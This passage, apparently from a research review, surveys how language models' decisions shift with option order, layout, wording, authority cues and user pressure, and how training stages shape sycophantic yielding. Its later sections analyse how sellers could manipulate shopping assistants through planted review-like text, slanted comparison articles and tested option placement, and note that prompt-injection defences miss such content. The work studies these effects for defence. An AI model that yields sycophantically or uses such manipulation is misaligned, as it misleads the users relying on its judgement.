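Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied uncertainty more directly in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, putting the right answer first instead of second changed accuracy by 1 or 2 points in four models and by 9 in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the passage, the gaps ranged from 3 to 37 points. When both answers were irrelevant to the question, swapping their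 order changed how often models picked a given answer by 18 to 54 points.

Labruna et al. describe this growth as exponential, but they tested only three levels of uncertainty, which is too few to establish that. The largest gaps are only approximate because some models gave many unusable replies in the harder versions. When both answers were irrelevant, for example, Llama chose neither about a quarter of the time.

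### Where the formula fails

The same study shows that b depends on what a model is comparing. Gemma-3-12B chose the first option 59% of the time when it compared two answers to a question, but the second 76% of the time when it compared two arguments from a Reddit debating forum. All five models favoured the second argument. The researchers suggest that models have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often comes as a reply to a weaker one, but they didn't test this.

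Cyclic averaging, a method for reducing order effects, provides a stricter test of whether the bias depends only on an option's position. It rotates the list one place at a time until every option has occupied every position, asks the question each time, and averages each option's log probabilities. If each position added a fixed amount to an option's score, every option would gain the same total, and the averaged answer couldn't depend on the original order. Huang, Teng and colleagues found that shuffling changed fewer than 1% of the averaged answers with two options, but 10% to 11% with 20. The bias must therefore depend on more than an option's position, perhaps on which options come before it.

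A confident answer in one order isn't necessarily stable either. Flip rates differed about fivefold between the least and most certain groups in the table above, but the average probability of the answer the model chose from the full list only ranged from 93% to 99.5%. In the formula, a probability near 1 can come from a large m, or from a small m and a large b, and it's impossible to tell which from a single order.

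*Maya a1* (2026) reports a direct sign of a large b in Laya, a typed decision model that was among the most sensitive to order in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' audit. A comment in Laya's code records that the scores of five identical options spread by 3.59. Because the options are identical, position must account for this spread, which makes one option about 36 times as probable as another.

Order may also affect m itself. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original piece of machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Some models chose correctly in only one of the two orders. In that order, the more capable models had identified the flaw in over 86% of cases, so they weren't right merely because they favoured one position. Order seems to influence whether a model finds the flaw or how heavily it weighs the flaw. Even when models were right in both orders, order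 often changed their stated confidence and the length of their reasoning.

### Passive exposure and prompt format

The formula also wrongly treats a cue's push as independent of the prompt's format. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied passive exposure, in which a model reads a text before making a decision but isn't told to agree with it. Eight models made 24 workplace decisions, such as whether to have a text proofread a second time before publishing it. Without any added text, they took the less cautious option 43% of the time. Reading about other organisations' failures lowered this by 25 percentage points on average, and reading about successes raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol shifted the most, by 50 points after reading reports of failure.

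Some of this may be reasonable, since other organisations' experience is evidence about risk. The researchers therefore asked five open models to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, a task with only one right answer. Reviews of packaging or appearance raised the probability of choosing the wrong product from 9.1% to 19.9%. Criticising the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 17.1 points, almost as much as praising it did (19.2 points). Much of the effect therefore came from mentioning the product rather than from giving a reason to choose it.

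In a third test, texts about other subjects raised acceptance of false claims about wind energy from 13.7% to 28.2%, but acceptance of true claims stayed at about 89%. A general push toward accepting claims explains this poorly, because it would also have raised acceptance of true claims by about 6 points. But some of the texts were more relevant than they seem. One false claim was that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes needs changing every 500 hours, and the text before it described a sawmill gearbox that needed frequent oil changes. A reader might reasonably find the claim more plausible after that.

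Zheng and colleagues repeated the workplace decisions in six formats. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the five open models made less cautious choices.

| Where the prompt said to answer only with a letter | Labels | After reports of failure | After reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | A/B | −8.5 | +14.8 |
| Nowhere | (A)/(B) | −10.2 | +21.4 |
| In the question | A/B | −16.0 | +19.5 |
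| In the question | (A)/(B) | −24.4 | +25.4 |
| In the system or developer message | A/B | −10.0 | +20.0 |
| In the system or developer message | (A)/(B) | −15.4 | +28.1 |

The same reports of failure had almost three times as much effect in one format as in another. The shape of σ could explain some of this, because a given push changes a probability less when it starts near 0 or 1. But σ can't reverse the direction of a push, and the direction did reverse in Mistral Small. The reports made it 24.4 points more cautious when they appeared in a user message and 13.9 points less cautious when they appeared as the output of a software tool.

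The switch to a tool altered the text's position and the structure of the conversation as well as its source, so it isn't clear which of these mattered. Still, no single value of c can produce both results. A better formula would be

P(X) = σ(m + b + c_f)

where c_f is the push of the cue in format f. A cue then has no single strength to compare with the strength of formatting, because formatting partly determines how well the cue works. Buecheler and colleagues' results for Jev also fit this, since the best-seller claim was worth far more when the product came first.

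Instructions and reasoning can change these effects too. Telling the models to evaluate external information critically reduced the effect of the failure reports by about 37%. Much of this reduction came from the models being more cautious even without a report, which is a change in m. Turning on reasoning raised the effect of the success reports on Qwen3-32B from 31 to 55 points. In 25 of the 48 reasoning traces that the researchers read, the model relied on the report despite mentioning its limits. These traces contain a justification for the model's choice, which may differ from what caused it.

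### Why position and labels might matter

Behavioural tests like these do not establish the cause. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results, which relate option bias to accuracy and uncertainty. Researchers can look for correlations by measuring a network's internal states and checking whether they vary with the answer. To get causal evidence, they can alter an internal state and see whether the answer changes.

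Attention may be one source of position bias. An attention head is a component that gives each token a set of weights over the tokens it can read, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. In most language models, a token can read only itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this restriction creates a position bias because the earlier a token appears, the more tokens its information can reach.

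*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, favours early positions more as networks get deeper. For example, if three tokens each divide their attention equally among the tokens they can attend to, the last token draws a third of its information from each after one layer. After two layers, it draws 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second token already carries information from the first. Position encodings, which tell the network how far apart tokens are, can partly offset this bias by favouring nearby tokens.

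Networks also carry each token's state forward from layer to layer. If each layer in the example keeps half of that state, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues include this carry-over in their analysis in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) and often find such U-shaped patterns. This could help explain why models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

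These theories describe how information flows through a network but don't predict which option it will choose, so they don't explain why Gemma favoured the first of two answers but the second of two arguments. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) also found that attention patterns don't closely match choices. With large sets of options, most models' choices clustered near the start of the list even though their attention patterns varied widely. The clustering remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the order of the options mattered more than their numbers.

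A model that answers with a letter has to select an option and then attach the right letter to it, and labels may have their effect at the second step. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied these steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal states. A probe could identify the position of the winning option soon after the model had read the last option, but the matching letter became readable only near the answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in place, the early signal still followed the option, not the letter.

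They then tested for causes with activation patching. In this method, researchers run a model on an original prompt and an altered one, copy an internal state from the first run into the second, and see how much of the original answer returns. Wong and colleagues measured this as

faithfulness = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

Each score shows how much of the model's original score for the original answer's letter patching restored, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Copying the part of the state that the probe reads had almost no effect right after the last option, although the probe could already identify the winner there. It had a strong effect at the last token before the answer. Information that a probe can read at some point in a network therefore doesn't necessarily control the answer from there.

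A label could thus affect the answer after the model has selected an option. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reported preliminary evidence that some attention heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla model identify the correct letter partly by its position in the list and partly by the label itself. According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), this behaviour doesn't fully carry over to labels other than A to D. That might help explain why new labels can change answers. But Wong and colleagues didn't test label or position bias, so nobody has shown that attaching the wrong letter to an option causes these flips.

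### Tracing layout and wording

In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of layout on internal states. They wrote each question in eight layouts by adding or removing spaces in two places and putting field labels such as "Question" in ordinary or capital letters. They counted a question as inconsistent if any layout led to a different answer. Without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 10% of common-sense questions and GPT-4o on 7%. On arithmetic problems with step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 75% and 13%. People were more consistent on a set of true-or-false questions. Two of three graduate students were almost perfectly consistent, and the third's answers varied more when the layout stayed the same than when it changed.

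The researchers then compared how many layout features differed between two versions of a question, how far apart the model's internal states were, and whether the answers matched.

| Comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correlation |
|---|---|
| More layout differences and greater internal distance | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Greater internal distance and matching answers | −0.31 to −0.64 |
| More layout differences and matching answers | −0.40 to −0.60 in 12 of 17 settings |

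Internal distance correlated most strongly with inconsistent answers in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues conclude that layout shifts the internal state, which then shifts the answer, because the network doesn't separate form from meaning. That may be right, but the evidence is correlational. Different tokens always produce somewhat different internal states, and a larger layout change could affect the states and the answers separately. The layouts also changed the spaces and capitals in the JSON reply that the model had to produce, so part of the effect may come from the task setup.

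Kang and colleagues also identified the layout from the final layer with over 99% accuracy. A network can encode that a label is in capitals without that affecting its answer, so this result doesn't show a fault. To establish the cause, researchers would need to keep the prompt fixed, move the network's internal state toward that of another layout, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

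The researchers also found that in 13 of 17 settings, the model was more consistent when it was more confident, as the margin formula predicts, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.67. Fine-tuning on the eight layouts usually made answers to new common-sense questions more consistent or left them about as consistent, but it did not teach the model to ignore layout in general. When the researchers tested it on familiar questions in 32 new layouts, accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, but inconsistency also rose, from 18% to 21%.

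In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) also altered internal states. They rewrote 239 policy statements in up to six ways. Two reversed the meaning, for example by adding "not". The other four were meant to preserve it, for example by making an active sentence passive or beginning with "It is the vaccination certificate that". Four small models then rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The rewrites meant to preserve the meaning typically moved Gemma-3-4B's ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while random variation between runs moved them by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

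The researchers used activation patching to copy the model's internal states at the last token of the prompt from its run on the original statement into its run on the rewritten one. Copying the full output of a middle or late layer often restored the original ratings. Copying only what the layer's attention or feed-forward part had added restored much less. Where they could run the test, the pattern was similar for all kinds of rewrite. They interpret this as a sign that the different rewrites affect ratings through a shared route in the model.

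This is causal evidence, but it doesn't locate the source of the effect. By the late layers, the state at the last token contains nearly everything the model uses to produce its rating, so copying that state should restore the original rating whatever caused the change. Huang, Padó and Weeber say they found places where patching is enough to restore the rating, but not where the sensitivity to wording begins.

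For statements with reversed meanings, the patching experiments used only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its rating, so those results show how the model handles negation when it succeeds. The causal evidence on wording changes that preserve meaning comes from only two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also cautions that patching results can depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the part copied and the measure of success.

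### Tracing persuasion

Researchers have traced persuasion in more detail. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked models from four open families factual questions with four options. Either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer preceded the options. For questions where the passage changed a right answer to the wrong one it argued for, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the neutral run. Replacing most components' outputs made almost no difference, but replacing those of a few attention heads in the middle layers restored much of the right answer's probability. In Llama-3, a single head in layer 17 had the largest effect.

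These heads appear to copy a choice rather than work one out. When one attends to an option, it passes that option's identity on toward the answer. Sun and colleagues found a single feature in the options' internal states that largely controls where the heads attend, and changing it steered the model's answer. Heads in earlier layers, which mostly attend to key words in the persuasive passage, alter this feature, so the later heads attend to the wrong option and copy it.

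When persuasion succeeded, the output of the main attention head jumped from the right answer's cluster to the wrong answer's, with little in between. Even a gradual influence could cause this jump, because attention weights can switch quickly when two options have nearly equal scores. The selected questions also don't explain why other persuasive passages fail.

Different cues can flip a decision through partly separate mechanisms. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) told models either that a verified source gave a certain wrong answer or that the user, a self-described expert, believed it. The verified-source note flipped 45% to 88% of right answers in seven of eight models. In the open models, Kumar and Chopra calculated the average change each cue made to the internal state, then removed that component while the model was answering. The table gives the results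 for Qwen3.5-27B, in percentage points.

| Component removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Source cue | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User cue | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant persona (a control) | 0.0 | −0.4 |

GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 showed the same pattern. OLMo-2's result was unclear because removing the control component also had a large effect. In a separate test, Kumar and Chopra added an authority component to the internal state when the prompt mentioned no source. At the most effective settings, this flipped 16% to 59% of right answers in four of five models, so the component can cause wrong answers by itself. The single c in the formula combines pushes that researchers can remove separately.

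### Whether formatting and persuasion share a route

None of these studies traces a formatting change and a persuasion cue through the same network. Sun and colleagues kept the order and labels of the options the same in each pair of prompts. Wong and colleagues moved letters and options but didn't test persuasion. Kang and colleagues varied layout but didn't alter internal states themselves.

Option order could plausibly affect decisions through the same attention heads as persuasion. The heads that Sun and colleagues identified select an option by attending to it, and position can also influence attention, so swapping the options might redirect these heads. Label bias could instead arise later, when the model attaches a letter to the option it has selected. In that case, restoring the heads' original attention would undo the effect of persuasion but not that of the label.

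Researchers could test this on close questions that one model answers differently after a swap of the options, after a change of labels and after a persuasive passage. Qwen3-8B would be a good candidate because it is sensitive to order and Wong and colleagues have already studied how it attaches letters to options. For each flip, researchers would restore the heads' original attention and see whether the original answer returned. They would need to match attention by option instead of by position, because a swap moves each option's tokens. If restoring attention reversed the flips from both order and persuasion, both would depend on the same step, and one repair might reduce both. If it reversed only the flips from persuasion, developers would need a separate repair for order.

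## What training teaches models about form and persuasion

Some sensitivity to position comes from how attention works, but a model learns most of its habits in training. Each of the three main training stages suggests a different reason form or persuasion might matter more.

| Training stage | What the model may learn | Prediction for form | Prediction for persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text that resembles the training data is easier to process | Unusual layouts and wording lower accuracy | No effect from unfamiliarity if the cue is in ordinary language |
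| Instruction tuning | Rules outrank incidental text | No protection against changes of layout or order | Appeals fail where a rule settles the matter |
| Preference training | Certain styles, and agreement with the user, earn approval | Long or heavily formatted texts win when the model is the judge | Users' opinions and objections change answers |

The pretraining explanation predicts that form affects outputs more than persuasion does. The instruction-tuning explanation predicts the same, but only for decisions under explicit rules. Preference training should make models easier to persuade, especially when the user applies the pressure. Most of the evidence is correlations or comparisons between finished models, though a few studies changed the training and measured the result.

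### Familiar text and accuracy

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ)]

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data usually has low perplexity, so researchers use it to estimate how familiar a prompt is.

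Gonen, Iyer and colleagues proposed that familiar prompts work better in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022). They wrote a few prompts for each task and expanded each set to about 100 or more through paraphrase and translation. On sorting news articles by topic, Meta's OPT-175B scored 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" and 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" Across all the prompts for that task, accuracy correlated at −0.77 with perplexity, their measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is to the model. The correlation was −0.20 to −0.51 on three other classification tasks, and near zero or slightly positive on the remaining three. Even the strong correlation may not be due to familiarity, because the better news prompt is also clearer about what the model should produce.

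A newer test supports the idea for wording. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) compared common and rare wordings of 738 school arithmetic problems, keeping only versions that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. All three main models were about 8 points more accurate with the common wording. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 71.5% with the common wording and 63.6% with the rare. But the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to write the rare versions with "less common, more complex words", so those versions were probably harder as well as less familiar.

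Other tests found no dependable link between perplexity and performance. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao, Cai and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each user request and compared models' replies with GPT-4's. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best. Perplexity did not reliably predict which wording would do badly, and the models agreed only weakly on which wordings were best. If common phrasing were the main advantage, models trained on similar web text should agree more, although noisy scores would also reduce agreement. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced the content words in logic problems with invented ones, which roughly tripled perplexity, and found that perplexity predicted performance poorly.

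Evidence on layout is scarce and mixed. *Sample Design Engineering* (2024) found that JSON prompts had by far the lowest perplexity, but they worked no better than plain lines when the prompt included worked examples, and worse after fine-tuning. Putting the instructions before the text instead of after it both lowered perplexity and improved results. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, report that prompt templates typically affect a model's token scores more than the questions do. This seems to be evidence that form has a strong influence, but a template also determines how an answer could begin, so the scores can change a lot without changing the answer.

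The probability of the answer may matter more than the probability of the prompt. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reached this conclusion for most of its tasks, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 decoded a simple cipher correctly 92% of the time when the answer was probable text and 47% when it was improbable. An unfamiliar answer label might similarly make a model less likely to choose that option, though decoding a cipher is very different from approving a loan.

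None of these studies changed the pretraining text, so they can't establish that familiarity causes the differences. Familiarity also doesn't explain the effect of option order well, since listing "deny" before "approve" hardly makes a prompt less familiar. It predicts that unusual prompts produce more mistakes, but it doesn't predict that they favour one outcome.

### What pretraining teaches about claims and sources

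Pretraining may also teach models habits of judgement. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by tuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, three times each with different random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including framing and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number). Models with the same base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data. On a measure of grouping from −1 to 1, sorting the models by base scored 0.104 and sorting them by instruction data scored 0.028.

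Both scores indicate weak grouping, and the two base models differ in size and design as well as in their pretraining text. Instruction tuning also greatly changed the strength of some biases. The bias toward judging valid arguments by how believable their conclusions are was close to zero in both base models, but 0.50 in the original tuned version of T5 and −0.32 in OLMo's. Most models kept the direction typical of their base after the researchers swapped the datasets. The grouping covers all 32 biases together, so it doesn't show where framing effects in particular come from.

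Base models also respond to who makes a claim. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model to the released one. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B". When B was wrong and the model had been right, the researchers calculated

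gap = log p(right answer) − log p(claimed answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The gap is a decision margin, so the model switches to the claimed answer only if the push toward it is at least as large as the original gap.

Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind for each family and dataset, and the base and released models differed in the same direction in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect had little to do with persuasion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, moved the models at least half as much as the professor's statement did.

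Later training widened the gap by a factor of about 2 to 20. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, although the claims pushed them at least as much. A wider gap should also make answers less likely to change when the layout does, so a lower flip rate after tuning is weak evidence that a model has learned to ignore either formatting or persuasion.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning creates most of a model's susceptibility to misleading cues. They tested seven such cues, including a suggested answer, a distracting fact and worked examples with wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B flipped its answer 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after tuning. Three other model families showed a similar pattern, but Qwen2.5-7B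 flipped more often as a base model (5,580 times) than after tuning (about 3,680).

These are counts of right answers that became wrong, so a base model that gives few right answers, or chooses the same letter for every question, will also have a low count. Gupta and colleagues' measurements of internal states are easier to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' results. In the four families other than Qwen, suggested answers left a clear trace in the base models, while the other cues left very little.

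### Rules above incidental text

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions to determine which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether the model satisfies a given instruction. In an example from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system message requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. A model that ranks the system message higher should write at least ten.

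*Control Illusion* (2025) found that most models don't consistently follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, probably because OpenAI had trained them to do this. When they acknowledged a conflict, they almost never followed the lower-priority instruction. But these models differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

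Models may respond more consistently to social cues than to the priority of the system message. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) describes earlier findings that models often ignore that priority but strongly obey cues of authority or consensus. Zeng's own analysis found that models represent system-user conflicts separately from social conflicts. Internal signs of conflict were stronger in the system-user cases, but the models consistently resolved only the social conflicts.

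The social tests don't show that authority overrides a rule. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes them, a single user message contains both requirements and attributes one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to a *Nature* article and the other to a personal blog. No higher-priority instruction forbids either requirement, so following the chief executive is a reasonable way to settle the conflict. The phrases that Geng and colleagues placed before an instruction also worked where no rule decided between the conflicting instructions.

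Chun and Elkins describe their loan and hospital results as consistent with an instruction hierarchy, though they don't attribute them to any particular part of training. A hierarchy would explain why hardship stories didn't change the models' decisions but a developer-style instruction to approve regardless did. It is less clear why the stories still had no detectable effect after the researchers removed the rule against them. The result also didn't depend on whether the answer form included a field for listing ignored facts.

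A simpler explanation is that clear-cut rules create wide margins, which would protect against layout changes as well as stories. A learned ranking would not protect against a new layout, so adding layout changes to Chun and Elkins's cases would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Developers can also train models to reduce order effects. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) used a prompting method that presents the options as a set, so that none comes first. Tuning Llama-2-7B on such prompts hardly changed its perplexity on Wikipedia text (12.66 before and 12.76 after), which suggests it kept its general language ability. The chat version's perplexity fell from about 17 to 15, and the researchers think the extra training may have undone some of its instruction tuning.

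### What preference training rewards

Preference training can reward style as well as substance. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both people and GPT-4 preferred longer responses, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4 also preferred emojis and links. In 49,865 human comparisons of chatbot responses, the preferred responses were on average 20% longer than the rejected ones. This is only a correlation, and longer responses may also be more helpful.

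These preferences concern the text a model writes, and they don't necessarily affect how it reads a prompt. A chatbot trained on them may use more bullet points but still reach the same verdict on a loan application whether it is written as bullet points or as a paragraph. The preferences are more likely to affect the verdicts of model judges and of reward models, which score responses during preference training, because formatting is part of what they judge. A judge that favours lists would produce a directed shift toward text that has them.

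Researchers have studied agreement with the user in more detail. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how preference training changes the chance that a model endorses a user's false belief. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p is the original chance of agreement, and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the new chance is

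p′ = p·w₁ / [p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀]

If training doubles the weight of agreeing responses, a 20% chance of agreement becomes 33%, but a 1% chance becomes only about 2%. Training therefore adds the most agreement where the model was already unsure.

Shapira and colleagues had reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions containing a user's mistaken belief. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average reward, and less common on the others. This procedure selects among responses without retraining the model, but its results match the direction the formula predicts.

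Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, retrained an instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. They then measured how often the model abandoned a right answer after the user objected. The eleven objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to claims that experts or most people disagreed.

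| Preference training | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Full set of preference data | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B's responses preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B's responses preferred to Qwen3-32B's | 0.6% |

The last two versions used the same responses with the preferences reversed, so their results are strong evidence that preference training can change how a model reacts to pressure. Of the two source models, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to abandon right answers. Across other pairs of source models, the ratio between the two models' rates of doing this explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

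Rewarded agreement doesn't explain this result well. The preferred responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), and almost none of the examples involved a user correcting the model. When Blank and colleagues trained on the preferred responses alone, yielding rose by less than half as much. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't reduce yielding. The model apparently picked up the habit from small differences spread throughout the data.

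The version with reversed preferences isn't necessarily the best one, because a model that rejected every objection would also have scored perfectly on this test.

Preference training doesn't always increase yielding. Tülu-3-8B became slightly less likely to yield when trained on its original preference data, but training on responses from the two Qwen models more than doubled how often it yielded. Yao and colleagues also found that Tülu-3 yielded most after instruction tuning and less after DPO, whereas OLMo-2 yielded more after every stage. In their tests, the base models mostly kept their right answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while released models abandoned more than half of their weakly held answers.

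The form of the exchange also changed how well persuasion worked. In tuned models, "I think the answer is B" flipped 12% to 52% of correct answers when the user put it before the question, but 61% to 100% when the user sent it after the model had answered.

### An experiment that varies all three stages

None of the experiments that altered training compared formatting with persuasion. A decisive one would start from a single open base model and vary three things independently:

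- further pretraining in which a chosen answer layout is common or rare
- instruction data with or without examples in which a rule outranks an emotional appeal
- preference data from source models with similar or very different rates of yielding to users, with length and formatting matched

This gives eight versions, or 24 models if each is trained with three random seeds. That would be enough to see whether the differences exceed the random variation between training runs that Itzhak and colleagues found. Each model would judge the same close cases after a change of layout, a swap of the options, a hardship story, an endorsement and a user's objection. The researchers would need to measure how far each change shifts a model's preference as well as how often it flips the verdict, because any stage of training might reduce flips just by widening the margin between the options. They would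 also have to include valid corrections to detect models that had become less likely to change any answer, even a wrong one.

If familiarity explains formatting effects, making a layout common in pretraining should remove its disadvantage without changing the effect of endorsements. If models learn to rank rules above appeals, the instruction examples should reduce the effect of hardship stories but not of layout. Changing the source models should mainly affect how often the model yields to an objection. An order effect that stayed the same in all 24 models would more likely come from the base model's original pretraining or the network's design.

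## What the comparison means for deliberate manipulation and defence

A seller who wants a shopping assistant to recommend its headphones can't use an influence that it doesn't control or can't predict. A flip rate counts every changed decision, including those that go to a competitor, so an effect can be large without being useful to a manipulator. It is useful only if it meets four conditions:

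- The manipulator controls the part of the input that produces the effect.
- The manipulator knows which option the effect will favour.
- The effect works on the models that make the real decisions.
- The effect survives simple defences, such as shuffling the options.

### Who controls each part of the input

| Setting | Order | Layout | Wording | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The shop or search service | Mostly the shop's template | The seller, in the product description | The seller, in the description; customers and the shop, through reviews and badges |
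| Ranking web pages or articles | The search system | The author, unless the system strips it out | The author | The author, who may also be reviewing the products |
| Grading answers or papers | Whoever runs the evaluation | The writer within the text, the evaluator around it | The writer | The writer, by adding a note; the evaluator, by supplying votes or ratings |

People who want to win a comparison can usually change how their own entry is worded, but the people running it usually set the order. A seller can rewrite its product description for free, though it may also be able to buy a better position through advertising. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) altered product descriptions using principles from human psychology that honest marketing also uses, and they note that such changes are hard to detect.

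*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested ways to promote products that a search had placed at the end of its results, using four models and 15 product categories. Before any text was added, the models mostly kept the search order, and the success rate was 0%. Adding text written like a review, or like someone reasoning about the purchase, put the products in the top three more than 85% of the time and in first place about 80% of the time. Sellers can't control the search order, but they could overcome its very strong effect by adding text. The advantage would probably shrink if competing sellers added similar text.

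### Why direction can matter more than size

Suppose a model chooses between two equally good products, and one seller can decide whether its product comes first or second. One position gives the product a 60% chance of being chosen and the other gives it 40%, so order moves the chance 10 points from the average of 50%. If the seller doesn't know which position is better and guesses, it gains 10 points half the time and loses 10 half the time. Its average gain is zero, so an endorsement that reliably adds 5 points is worth more to it.

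The general formula is

expected gain = a × (2q − 1) × s

Here s is the size of the effect, q is the probability that the manipulator has its direction right, and a is the share of the effect that reaches the decision. The share a is 0 if the manipulator can't make the change or if a defence cancels it. A 10-point effect beats a reliable 5-point cue only if q is above 75%.

The seller can raise q by testing the model. If it submits 11 trial requests with its product listed first and goes by the majority of the results, it will identify the better position about 75% of the time and gain 5.1 points on average. With 65 requests, it will be right about 95% of the time and gain 9 points. After testing, order therefore adds more than the endorsement does, as long as the seller can set the order. If the shop shuffles its listings, the gain from order is zero again, while the endorsement still adds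 5 points.

The seller may have to repeat such tests for each model, because the effects of particular layouts are only weakly correlated between models. The social phrases that worked best on one open model, however, tended to work best on the others too. Some persuasive cues still push models away from the option they are meant to support.

### Slanted product comparisons

Shopping assistants often rely on articles that compare products, and the writers of these articles can favour one product in many ways. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) presents FramingBench, a test of 19 influence techniques from research on communication and advertising. It rewrites articles using each technique, keeps the product specifications the same, and measures how the product rankings of seven models, including GPT-5.4, change in ten consumer domains. The strongest technique put the chosen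 product first in 76% of cases.

This figure is a final success rate, and the gain depends on how often the product came first before the rewrite. The technique added 66 points if the product had won 10% of the time, but 26 if it had won half the time. The figure is also the best of 19 results, so it is comparable to the effect of the best layout, not a typical one. Even with specifications such as weight and battery life fixed, an article can add new claims, such as that experts prefer the product.

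FramingBench is still strong evidence that this kind of influence meets most of the four conditions. An author controls the article, chooses which product to favour, and can influence models from several developers. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* also reports that the techniques were largely unaffected by standard defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model reads. A slanted article may contain no instructions for these defences to detect.

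Cleaning up the documents before the model read them worked better, as did having users state their own criteria. When someone asks for the cheapest magnesium supplement per gram of magnesium, an article's tone has less influence on the answer. This fits the finding that hardship stories hardly changed loan decisions when the lending rules were explicit.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

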